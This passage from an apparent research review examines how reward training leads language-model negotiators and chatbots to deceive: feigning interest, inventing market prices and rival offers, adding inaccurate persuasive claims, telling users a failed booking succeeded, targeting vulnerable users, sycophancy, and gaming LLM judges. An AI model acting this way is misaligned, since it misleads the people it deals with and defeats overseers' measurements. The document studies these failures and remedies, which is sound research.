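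A sceptical seller could do some of the checking. If a seller who doesn't believe the claim stays at $40, the buyer loses nothing by lying. If that seller walks away instead, lying is profitable on average only when more than two-thirds of sellers believe the claim. Lying is therefore more profitable with training partners that accept every factual claim than with people who ask for a link.

### Feigned interest and made-up market prices

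The earliest evidence comes from the Deal-or-No-Deal agents of 2017. Lewis and colleagues found that an agent sometimes asked for items that were worth nothing to it, so that it could later give them up as a "compromise". The agent loses no points by conceding these items. The trick is unusually effective in this game because every item has value to at least one player, so an item that is worthless to the agent is always worth something to its partner.

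Lewis and colleagues also explained why an agent trained for reward might deceive more than one trained by imitation. The people in their dataset were generally honest, so a model that imitates them gives deceptive messages a low probability, even when those messages would lead to high scores. Choosing messages by expected score removes this protection against deception. The explanation is plausible, but they describe examples without reporting how often each type of agent feigned interest, so the size of the effect is unknown.

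In SocialRL (Microsoft), 3.7% of the untrained buyer's messages in the Craigslist game referred to market prices or comparable listings, compared with 29.6% after supervised fine-tuning. The game gives the buyer no information about comparable prices, so Hua and colleagues conclude that the buyer made up some of these references, and they list this as a limitation.

The increase came from imitation, before any reward was used. The example negotiations taught the buyer to cite the market, and the reward depends only on the final price, so it gave the buyer no reason to stop when it had nothing to cite. PPO then moved the buyer towards another kind of pressure, with phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" appearing in 13.3% of messages. Hua and colleagues don't report how often the buyer invented prices after PPO, or whether those claims won better deals. A designer who wants an honest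 negotiator should therefore check the example conversations as well as the reward.

### Is bluffing a fault in a negotiator?

One reply to this evidence is that people bluff when they bargain, and everyone involved knows it. A purchasing agent that revealed its price limit whenever asked would serve its principal badly. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers allow some bluffing. They forbid false statements of material fact, but the official comment says that a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as material facts.

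The defence is strongest for withholding a limit. A buyer who doesn't mention its $50 maximum leaves the seller uninformed without giving the seller a false belief. Much of what Hua and colleagues' buyer learned was this kind of withholding. The share of messages revealing its private target price fell from 52.7% to 1.0% after imitation.

Exaggerating firmness is harder to judge. When Liu and colleagues' cologne buyer falsely called $30 its limit, the bluff seems to have worked, because the seller noted in its private reasoning that the buyer had capped its offer and then recommended accepting. But the seller, an ordinary model with no training in negotiation, had also bluffed by saying it couldn't go below $30 when its cost was $23.24. Both claims were about the speaker's own willingness to deal, and experienced bargainers discount such claims.

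The convention that excuses "this is my final offer" doesn't cover an invented rival offer, which is a claim about the world outside the negotiation. The seller can't discount it in the same way, because real rival offers exist and a sensible seller should respond to them. If buyers often lie about rival offers, honest buyers who have them lose a useful argument.

The boundaries are not always clear. The cologne buyer also said that it was "really tight on budget" while offering $10, which is partly a bargaining posture and partly a claim about its finances. The appeal to convention also assumes that both sides know the convention, and a person selling an old bicycle may not expect a buyer that has practised 30,000 negotiations. A reasonable default reward would not penalize withholding information but would penalize false claims about products, prices and other offers, and the principal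 would decide how much false firmness to allow.

### Persuasion with more claims and less accuracy

In political persuasion, the reward can be a change in someone's opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

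Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to serve as a reward model, predicting how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The persuading model's weights stayed the same, so any change in accuracy came only from choosing among its replies.

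| Change to the open-weight Llama models | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating successful conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Models that developers had already tuned extensively gained less, 0.63 points on average.

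Lying may not have caused the gains in persuasion. Across the experiments, models persuaded people more when they made more factual claims, and the reward model favoured replies with more of them. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive. They also told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. However, that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of heavy fabrication.

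Whether false claims persuade or merely accompany persuasion makes little difference to the person in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average condition made 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one. The distinction does matter for remedies, because if false claims do little of the persuading, a designer could penalize them without losing much persuasive effect.

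### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when models compete for customers, voters and readers. In the sales task, a model received a real product description and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose between the pitches, and the model learned to imitate the one most of them preferred. The customers had only the pitches to compare, so they could not check claims against the product description. In place of product descriptions, the election task used candidates' biographies and the social media task used news articles.

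El and Zou trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o then checked the new messages against the source material. The table shows results for text feedback, a method in which the model also learns to predict the audience's comments. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task and problem | Model | Win rate over untrained model | Problem rate before | Problem rate after |
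|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Problems became more common in five of these six comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In the sixth, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competition for attention doesn't always reward falsehood.

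The figures in the paper's abstract make the effects look larger and neater than they are. The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. That rise is relative, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches among the 1,024 test products. The two figures also come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the method that increased misrepresentation by 14.0% raised sales by 5.9 points. The abstract's election figures also combine results from different models.

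Deception may not have caused the gains. With the simpler training method, which only imitates the preferred pitches, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its win rate barely moved from 50%. Some of the errors also don't look like selling points. One pitch called a watch case silicone when the description named no material, and one news post changed a death toll from at least 78 to 80. Training on lively promotional text may make a model more specific and less careful, whether or not the audience cares about the invented details.

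The clearest finding outside the simulation is that people shown pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated customers' 55.9%. The experiment didn't test whether the descriptions people preferred were the misleading ones.

### Rewarding user approval

User approval is an even easier reward to collect, since many chat products already have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated training on this feedback with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best and worst conversations using Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs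 only examples marked as good or bad.

Williams and colleagues built four kinds of situation, and the model learned a different harmful behaviour in each:

- When users talked about their problems as if to a therapist, it encouraged plans such as returning to drug use, if the user wanted encouragement.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
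- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the risks.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed strongly with whatever view the question implied.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The booking case most resembles the invented rival offer because the user can't see the failed tool call and rates the conversation before discovering there is no ticket. Even a sensible and attentive user would therefore give the wrong rating.

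The study's most worrying result came from the therapy case, where Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to target these users even when they made up only 2% of the total, and it behaved normally with everyone else.

Suppose, for example, that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that harmful encouragement raises their ratings by 0.5 and lowers everyone else's by 0.5. If the model encourages everyone, its average rating falls by 0.48, so training discourages the behaviour. If it can recognise vulnerable users from what they write, encouraging only them raises the average by 0.01. The gain is tiny, but nothing in the reward offsets it. A tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

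The simulation may have made vulnerable users easier to recognize than they would be in reality. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied independence. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as users having a good experience whenever they choose the harmful action. The study shows that a chatbot can learn through ordinary training to identify and exploit vulnerable users if they exist and reveal their vulnerability, but it can't establish how many real users fit that description.

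In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more flattering, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI said in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its standard evaluations and trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The account doesn't measure how much the new reward contributed by itself, so it supports the idea that rewarding users' approval can encourage flattery but doesn't show how strong the effect was.

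### Training the agent to leave accurate beliefs

The most direct remedy with measured results is to put deception into the reward as a cost. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure deception by its effect on the listener. They list the relevant facts, such as whether a house has a garage, and have a language model estimate the listener's beliefs about each fact before and after the conversation. They call the result belief misalignment:

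misalignment = (distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) / n

The distance is the sum of the gaps between what the listener believes and what is true, and n is the number of utterances by the agent. Suppose the seller in the bargain thinks there is a 10% chance that the buyer has a rival offer, and the buyer's false claim raises this to 80%. The distance grows by 0.7. If the buyer spoke three times, the misalignment is 0.7/3, or about 0.23.

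This measure can catch a true statement that leaves a false impression, which a count of false statements would miss. Across 60 conversations, its correlation with human ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. But the formula treats silence as harmless. If a buyer already assumes that the house has a garage and the seller never mentions that it doesn't, the buyer's belief stays wrong, but the misalignment is zero.

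In a negotiation, the list of facts should cover the product and the market but leave out private limits. Misalignment is negative when the listener's beliefs become more accurate, so if the list included the buyer's $50 limit, the buyer could earn reward by announcing it. Training would then undo the discretion that Hua and colleagues' agents had learned.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house. They trained it on about 9,700 pairs of dialogues and tested it on 2,400. Both scores in the table use a scale from 0 to 1. REINFORCE is a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO.

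| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Developer's instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, against deception | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both aims | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE, against deception | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, against deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

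PPO reduced misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned version, but the task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Abdulhai and colleagues write that there was no significant sacrifice in performance, but a loss of about a quarter would matter to a company using the model as a sales agent.

Honesty may not have caused the loss, however. The KTO seller trained only for the task also scored 0.40, well below the model it started from, so something about the training seems to have hurt performance regardless of the aim. Adding the task reward to KTO's honesty reward changed almost nothing. Measuring how honesty affects task performance would require a PPO seller trained only for the task, and Abdulhai and colleagues don't report one. Imitating filtered conversations looks like the better option on these figures, since it cut misalignment to 0.25 with no loss of task reward.

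The PPO result is also weak because the same measure served as the training reward and the test. The human ratings covered only conversations by ordinary models, so nobody checked whether people also found the PPO seller more honest. The seller could have learned to score well on the model's estimates of the listener's beliefs without becoming more honest. Any judge-based reward has this problem.

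### Instructions, filters and extra scores

Telling models to be truthful is a simpler remedy, but it has given mixed results. When Abdulhai and colleagues tried it in the house task, misalignment fell from 0.48 to 0.33 for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model but rose from 0.67 to 0.75 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. El and Zou instructed their models to be truthful throughout, and most still became less accurate.

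The effect of general instruction tuning, which developers use partly to make models safer, also depends on the task. In the same experiments, the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama misled listeners much less than the base model when giving nutrition advice (0.13 compared with 0.44) but more when selling a house (0.49 compared with 0.37). A nutritionist can usually persuade a patient with the truth, while someone selling a small house with no garage has more to gain from a false impression. A model's good behaviour as an adviser is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave as a negotiator.

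Williams and colleagues tried two ways to stop models from manipulating users. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. Using a judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, though in some settings the model learned subtler manipulation that the judge didn't catch. As in the bargain, training reinforced the behaviour that escaped detection.

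The judge could also score honesty as an extra dimension. SOTOPIA already has a score for breaking social rules, but GPT-4's ratings on it agreed poorly with people's, so it would make a noisy training signal. Adding dimensions can also have a downside, as Yu and colleagues found with believability. They didn't test honesty, so its effect is unknown.

If the designer averages the price and honesty scores, a large enough gain in price can outweigh the penalty for a lie. Multiplying the scores is stricter. If a caught lie sets the whole reward to 0, the $35 deal is worth 0.75 × (1 − q) on average, which is less than the honest 0.50 whenever q, the share of lies the checker catches, is more than a third. But a false alarm also reduces the reward for an honest deal to 0.

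### Limiting the claims an agent can make

Deception is much easier to detect when the agent has a fixed set of facts to draw on. In the Craigslist game, the buyer never sees comparable listings, so a program could treat any specific market price the buyer cites as unsupported. Liu and colleagues' software already intercepts seller messages that go below cost, and a similar filter could block buyer messages that mention a rival offer the principal hasn't supplied. Designers could also require the agent to name the fact behind each claim in a separate part of its message, next to the formal move that states its price.

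Such a filter would catch "$33 at another shop" more reliably than "this seems expensive compared with what's out there". If it also blocked all vague comparisons, it would block some legitimate arguments. A filter that stops a lie before the seller reads it has an advantage over a penalty, because the lie can't win the $5. But the agent would still have an incentive to find wording that gets through.

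None of these projects measured how much a limit on claims would reduce task success. The political persuasion results suggest that the reduction might be small, since imitation made the Llama models' claims more accurate without making them less persuasive. Bargaining could be different, because a rival offer bears directly on the lowest price the seller should accept, while a false statistic is one of many claims in a political conversation. An honest $50 buyer without a real rival offer may have to pay $40.

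## Checking that a higher score is a real improvement

A higher score after training can mean that the agent has become better at its task, has learned which wording raises the judge's score, or has learned how to handle one particular partner. Researchers need to rule out both of the last two explanations in open-ended conversation, but only the last one in price bargaining, where a program computes the score.

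SOTOPIA-RL is a useful example because Yu and colleagues changed the judge, changed the partner, asked people to evaluate the agent, and published the results. They concluded that reward hacking did not explain the agent's gains, but their results leave more doubt than that conclusion suggests.

### Change the judge

If a gain disappears when another model scores the conversations, the agent has probably adapted to the first judge. The table shows goal scores from five judges on the 14 hard scenarios, with the imitation-trained model as the partner throughout.

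| Judge | Imitation only | Goal-only reward | Combined reward | Gain from combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 6.76 | 7.35 | 8.25 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.06 | 6.49 | 7.35 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 | 7.05 | 7.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.19 | 7.49 | 8.05 | 0.56 |

The agent trained with the combined reward scores higher with every judge, so the gain probably isn't due to a quirk of GPT-4o. It could still come from a preference that all five judges share. If each judge added half a point for longer, warmer messages, an agent that learned to write them would gain half a point from all five without achieving anything more, and adding a sixth judge with the same preference wouldn't reveal the problem.

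In *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had three newer judges score the same saved dialogues, 450 for each agent. All three ranked the agent trained with the paper's method, TACT, first on goal completion. But the scores varied a lot between judges. Kimi K2.6 gave the trained agent 4.19, while DeepSeek-v4-pro gave the untrained one 4.33, so scores from different judges can't be compared across papers.

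Their results also include a gain that did not hold across judges. On the hard scenarios, a simpler training method raised the goal score by 0.23 when DeepSeek-v4-pro was the judge and lowered it by 0.21 when GLM-5.2 was. Both scored the same dialogues, so the disagreement comes entirely from the judges.

### Change the partner

An agent that has learned one partner's weaknesses should lose its advantage with other partners. Yu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as the judge.

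| Partner | Imitation only | Goal-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained model | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 |

The agent trained with the combined reward does better than imitation with all five partners, but its lead ranges from 1.48 points with GPT-4o to 0.17 with Claude. The goal-only agent fails the check because it does worse than imitation with two of the partners. The paper reports "consistent improvement", but the combined agent's gains are consistent only in direction, not in size.

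The previous test changed only the judge, and this one changed only the partner. Wang and colleagues changed both when they compared SOTOPIA-RL with SocialRL (Fudan). Across four partners, SOTOPIA-RL raised the average share of goals achieved from 42.3% to 48.6% but lowered the average relationship score from 0.31 to 0.26, on a scale from −1 to 1. With Qwen3.5-35B as the partner, the relationship score fell from 0.32 to 0.18. Relationship is one of the three things that SOTOPIA-RL rewards, and it had improved in the original tests with the imitation-trained partner. The different judge may account for some of the reversal.

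A method's lead over its rivals can also shrink when the partner changes. SAVOIR's lead over SOTOPIA-RL was 0.50 with GPT-4o as the partner, but Feng and colleagues found a lead of only 0.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SAVOIR's score was a further 11% lower with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18% lower with Gemini 3 Pro. A tougher partner would lower most agents' scores, so the lower scores alone don't show that training helped less. Showing that would require testing the untrained model with the same partners.

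### Ask people

Human ratings can expose a preference that all the judges share. Yu and colleagues report the following goal scores for the hard scenarios.

| Agent | GPT-4o's score | People's score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.674 |
| Goal-only reward | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.754 |
| Combined reward | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.866 |

From SOTOPIA-π to the combined reward, the score from GPT-4o rises by 0.97 and the score from people by 0.48. The two gains are almost equal between SOTOPIA-π and the goal-only agent (0.37 and 0.39), so the whole discrepancy arises between the goal-only agent and the combined reward, where GPT-4o's score rises by 0.60 and people's by 0.09. The five judges' scores rise by 0.56 to 0.90 in that same step, so the judges agree with one another much better than with people.

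A bias shared by the judges would produce this pattern, but so could chance. According to the paper's appendix, four internal annotators rated 28 conversations per agent, two from each of the 14 scenarios. Two annotators rated each conversation without knowing which method had produced it. The paper doesn't report uncertainty for the average human ratings.

As a rough estimate, if goal scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 28 conversations has a standard error of 2/√28, or about 0.38, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 0.53. The 95% interval around the gain of 0.09 then runs from about −0.96 to +1.14, which includes both zero and GPT-4o's 0.60. Even the larger human gain of 0.48 isn't clearly different from zero. Comparing the agents scenario by scenario might narrow these intervals, but probably not by enough.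 When Gong and colleagues did this for the same 14 scenarios, with 70 dialogues per agent, their intervals still extended 0.6 to 1.0 points on either side.

The human and GPT-4o averages also cover different sets of conversations. The GPT-4o column repeats the averages from the main experiment, which used ten pairs of characters per scenario, while people rated conversations from only two. Some of the discrepancy may therefore come from which conversations people read. Publishing GPT-4o's average over the 28 rated conversations would settle this without new annotation. The annotators also rated the imitation-only model, which was the starting point for reinforcement learning, but the results table omits its human score, so there is no human estimate of the gain from reinforcement learning.

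The human ratings therefore don't show whether the extra gain from combining three rewards is real, and the evidence is not enough to support the claim that reward hacking played no part in it.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

Researchers often defend a judge by its correlation with human ratings. Suppose that, for conversations by one agent, the judge's score is exactly

judge = a + b × people

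The correlation is then 1 for any a and any positive b. If b is the same for the old and the new agent, the gain that the judge reports is

judge's gain = (a for new agent − a for old agent) + b × people's gain

A judge can rank each agent's conversations in the same order as people do and still report an improvement that people don't see. Suppose people give four conversations by the old agent scores of 4, 5, 6 and 7, and give four by the new agent the same scores. If the judge gives the old agent 5, 6, 7 and 8 and the new agent 6, 7, 8 and 9, it reports a gain of one point, although people scored the two agents equally.

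SOTOPIA-RL's results look somewhat like this. The combined agent has the highest correlation, at 0.866, but also the largest gap between GPT-4o's average score and people's. GPT-4o's average is 1.92 points higher for this agent, compared with 1.41 for the goal-only agent. SOTOPIA-π had already reported in 2024 that its GPT-4 judge overrated agents trained specifically for social interaction. This is unsurprising when the same kind of judge also picks the training examples, because training then favours whatever the judge overrates.

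The audit of SocialRL (Fudan) has the same limitation, although the automatic scores agreed closely with human ratings. Across 100 dialogues, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 for goal achievement and 0.95 for the change in the relationship. For individual turns, the correlation was 0.82 over 497 records. This is good evidence that the judge's scores separate successful conversations from failed ones, and the comparison would have exposed a judge that scored more or less at random.

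The judge could still be biased towards trained agents even if its verdicts correlate strongly with people's. Suppose that 50 of the dialogues came from trained agents and 50 from untrained ones, that people also gave pass-or-fail verdicts, and that about half the dialogues passed. A correlation of 0.93 would then mean three or four disagreements. If these were all failures by trained agents that the judge had passed, they would inflate the trained agents' success rate by 6 to 8 points, compared with an average gain from training of 10.7 points on this benchmark. Nothing suggests that the errors were so lopsided, but separate human averages for trained and untrained agents would show whether they were.

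Feng and colleagues asked five annotators to rate how strategic the agents' replies were, and they preferred SAVOIR to SOTOPIA-RL. Their agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Under the guidelines, only replies with several tactical elements, such as anchoring and timing, could earn the top score of 5, so an agent could earn a 5 and still lose the deal. The study can therefore show whether people find SAVOIR's replies more skilful, but not whether SAVOIR achieves more of its goals. The annotators also clearly preferred SAVOIR's division of credit, but they made only 70 judgements about it (47 for SAVOIR and 11 for SOTOPIA-RL), covering 14 scenarios.

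### Read the transcripts

An average score may not show what the judge counts as success. In a board-game example from Wang and colleagues, Ethan's goal is to speed up Benjamin's play without harming their friendship. When the untrained model plays Ethan, Benjamin proposes a limit of one minute per turn and Ethan agrees. The judge gives Ethan 0 because the solution came from Benjamin. When the trained model plays Ethan, Ethan suggests a timer, they settle on ninety seconds, and the judge gives him 1. Benjamin also asks Ethan to enforce the rule later, so the second agreement may be firmer. But a principal who only wanted a faster game might prefer the first conversation, which would count as a failure in a table of success rates.

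An example from Feng and colleagues raises a similar doubt about a reward model. A buyer named William wants a phone for less than $500. He offers $500, drops back to $480 when the seller mentions a rival buyer, and later threatens to leave unless the seller accepts $480. Feng and colleagues praise SAVOIR for recognising a sophisticated strategy that other models often treat as uncooperative. A real seller might also find withdrawing an offer uncooperative, and the published conversation stops before the seller answers.

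Authors usually choose the transcripts they print, so published examples can reveal a problem but can't show that problems are rare. A random sample is better, ideally with a second sample of the conversations on which judges and people disagree most. Even then, a reader who finds no instance of a particular fault in 30 random transcripts can conclude only that it probably affects fewer than about one conversation in ten.

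### Measure what the reward left out

Training can raise the rewarded scores while making the agent worse in other ways. SOTOPIA-RL's agent, for example, became worse at keeping secrets, and doubling the weight on the goal lowered its secret score further, from −0.61 to −1.31. Gong and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested the published SOTOPIA-RL model with a new partner and a new judge. Its secret score of −0.88 was the worst of the eight agents in their main comparison, and the next worst was −0.44.

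An unrewarded measure is useful only if the judge can tell agents apart on it. In Yu and colleagues' tests on hard scenarios, GPT-4o gave every agent a believability score between 8.78 and 9.01, so the lack of any decline after training is weak evidence that believability was preserved. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the judge, scores covered more of the scale, and SOTOPIA-RL received 6.94, the lowest of the eight agents.

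SOTOPIA-RL's agent did well on two general safety tests. With ordinary instructions, it was less likely than the imitation model to continue a text in a toxic way (0.50 compared with 0.78), and its accuracy on moral questions stayed at 0.86. But an agent can pass both tests and still mislead a partner to get a better deal. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that current tests may not fully capture manipulation and deception.

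### Length as a rival explanation

SOTOPIA-RL's agent writes longer messages than SOTOPIA-π's agent and also has longer conversations, averaging 19.6 turns (the limit is 20) compared with 10.8. Altogether it produces nearly four times as much text. The extra text might persuade the partner, or it might only give the judge more signs of effort to credit.

The aim of TACT is to reach goals without the extra words. It starts from an utterance by a 4-billion-parameter student model. A larger model proposes two alternatives, one that keeps the content but shortens it and another that may change the tactic. A simulated partner replies once to each version. TACT then computes

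value = I / C

C is the length of the utterance in tokens (words or pieces of words). I is the rise in the average log-probability that the student assigns to the text of its own goal after reading the utterance and the reply. Both alternatives need a positive I. The short version must also have fewer tokens than the original, and the new tactic must have a higher I. The larger model then reads the eligible alternative with the highest value and gives the student token-by-token feedback on its original utterance.

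The table shows results on all 90 SOTOPIA scenarios, with the untrained 4B model as the partner. Tokens are the agent's total for a conversation, and turns include both speakers.

| Agent | Goal score | Tokens | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 4B | 4.33 | 300 | 13.1 |
| Untrained 4B, told to be concise | 4.69 | 235 | 13.0 |
| Imitation, then SDPO | 5.28 | 436 | 14.4 |
| SOTOPIA-RL (7B) | 4.79 | 1,104 | 16.9 |
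| TACT | 5.61 | 281 | 14.2 |

SOTOPIA-RL started from a different base model, so its row isn't a before-and-after comparison with the untrained 4B model. The row does show that one agent can use about four times as many tokens as another and achieve less. Telling the untrained model to be concise raised its score, so this judge doesn't simply reward length. GPT-4o might do so, and the published results can't show whether length explains SOTOPIA-RL's gain.

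Two experiments could show whether longer messages raised the score by affecting the judge or by influencing the partner. The first is to shorten the saved transcripts without changing any offer, reason or commitment, and have the judge score them again. If the score falls, the judge was rewarding the extra words. The second is to limit both agents to the same number of words and run the conversations again. This would show whether the longer messages had influenced the partner.

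TACT's result needs some caution. Gong and colleagues evaluated 96 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) on SOTOPIA scenarios during development, and the reported agent is a selected checkpoint. Its lead over SDPO is 0.34, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.65 that does not account for this selection. To test whether higher values of I predict success, they also continued conversations from both the original utterances and the alternatives. Across 351 comparisons, the rank correlation between the advantage in I and the change in the final goal score was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. TACT's choices led to about the same goal scores as random choices among the eligible alternatives. The trained agent may well be better, but this test gives little reason to credit the formula that picks the alternatives.

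### A minimum set of checks to report

A paper that claims an improvement in social skill should report at least the following:

1. Scores for the trained agent and its starting model from two or more judges by different developers, all scoring the same saved conversations.
2. The gain with each of several partners that training didn't use, including a stronger one, and not only the average gain.
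3. Blind human ratings of goal completion for both agents, with the human gain, its uncertainty, and the judge's gain on the same conversations.
4. A random sample of transcripts, along with those on which people and the judge disagree most.
5. Every score that the reward left out, plus words per message and turns per conversation.
6. The number of training runs and checkpoints tested, and how the authors chose the one they report.

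Human ratings cost the most. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gain requires about 250 conversations per agent, spread over many more than 14 scenarios. A project that can't afford that can still publish a smaller study with a confidence interval to show how large a gain or loss it might have missed. For the $50 buyer, a program can score the price in place of the judges and human raters, but people would still have to assess how the buyer treated the seller.

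## Testing whether social skill transfers beyond the training scenarios

Transfer means improvement on scenarios, partners or tasks that training didn't include. A buyer agent trained on 802 products with one seller might next face a new product, a new seller, a meeting to schedule, an argument between friends, or a person. Each case is further from the agent's training than the one before, and there is less evidence about transfer to it.

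### New products and settings

Liu and colleagues' buyer earned a reward of 0.766 on 128 products it had not seen in training, but the seller and the rules were the same. Wang and colleagues set aside 259 of their 1,773 SOTOPIA-π scenarios to test SocialRL (Fudan). They also tested it on the original SOTOPIA scenarios, where training raised the 10-point goal score by an average of 0.93 on the full set and 0.71 on the hard set. These results make it unlikely that the agents had only memorised particular products or scenarios.

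*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* trained sellers on contracts in eight fields of business and then tested them in a ninth, used-car sales, with the same structure of issues. It trained four model sizes at two learning rates, and only two of the eight resulting sellers had gains on car sales that were clearly above zero. On a scale from −0.3 (no deal) to 1, a 12-billion-parameter seller gained 0.032 on car sales, about half its gain across all nine fields. A 2.3-billion-parameter seller gained 0.059, more than its overall gain of 0.037. Each seller had only 128 car negotiations, so the lack of a clear gain in the other six is weak evidence that the skill failed to transfer. The study had planned to double that number of negotiations but did not because of the cost.

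Most of these tests do not measure whether a model forgets easier tasks as it learns harder ones. In *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence*, Luo (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on coordination tasks such as arranging a team lunch. The model improved on all five main measures and showed no forgetting across three levels of difficulty. Training and testing both used Luo's own benchmark, so the result shows only that the model kept its skill within one setting.

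### New partners

Liu and colleagues tested their buyer against gpt-5.4 with high reasoning, a stronger seller than the one it had trained with. In separate tests, they instructed the seller to beg for a higher price, to insult the buyer, or to refuse nearly every offer. The table gives average rewards.

| Seller | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer | gpt-5.4 buyer | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
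| Training partner | 0.013 | 0.766 | 0.402 | 0.75 |
| gpt-5.4 | −0.274 | 0.408 | 0.182 | 0.68 |
| Begging | −0.017 | 0.695 | 0.380 | 0.71 |
| Insulting | −0.158 | 0.499 | 0.126 | 0.66 |
| Unyielding | −0.369 | 0.117 | −0.001 | 0.49 |

The gain from training falls only from 0.75 to 0.68 when the seller is gpt-5.4. The trained buyer's reward falls by almost half against this seller, but the untrained buyer also does much worse, and the gpt-5.4 buyer loses more than half of its reward. Against the unyielding seller, the trained buyer gets 13% of the surplus in completed deals, while the gpt-5.4 buyer gets less than 2%. In the $50 bargain, a 13% share would mean paying about $47.

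Part of the gain from training comes from avoiding penalties rather than from better bargaining. With gpt-5.4 as the seller, the untrained buyer reached a deal in 60.5% of negotiations and got 3.9% of the surplus in those deals, which would average to about +0.02. Its actual average was −0.274, so penalties for exceeding its limit or breaking the message format must have lowered its average by about 0.30. The same calculation gives a reduction of about 0.16 with the training partner. Without these penalties, the gain from training would be about 0.59 with the training partner and 0.38 with gpt-5.4. Staying within the rules therefore seems to transfer better than getting a low price.

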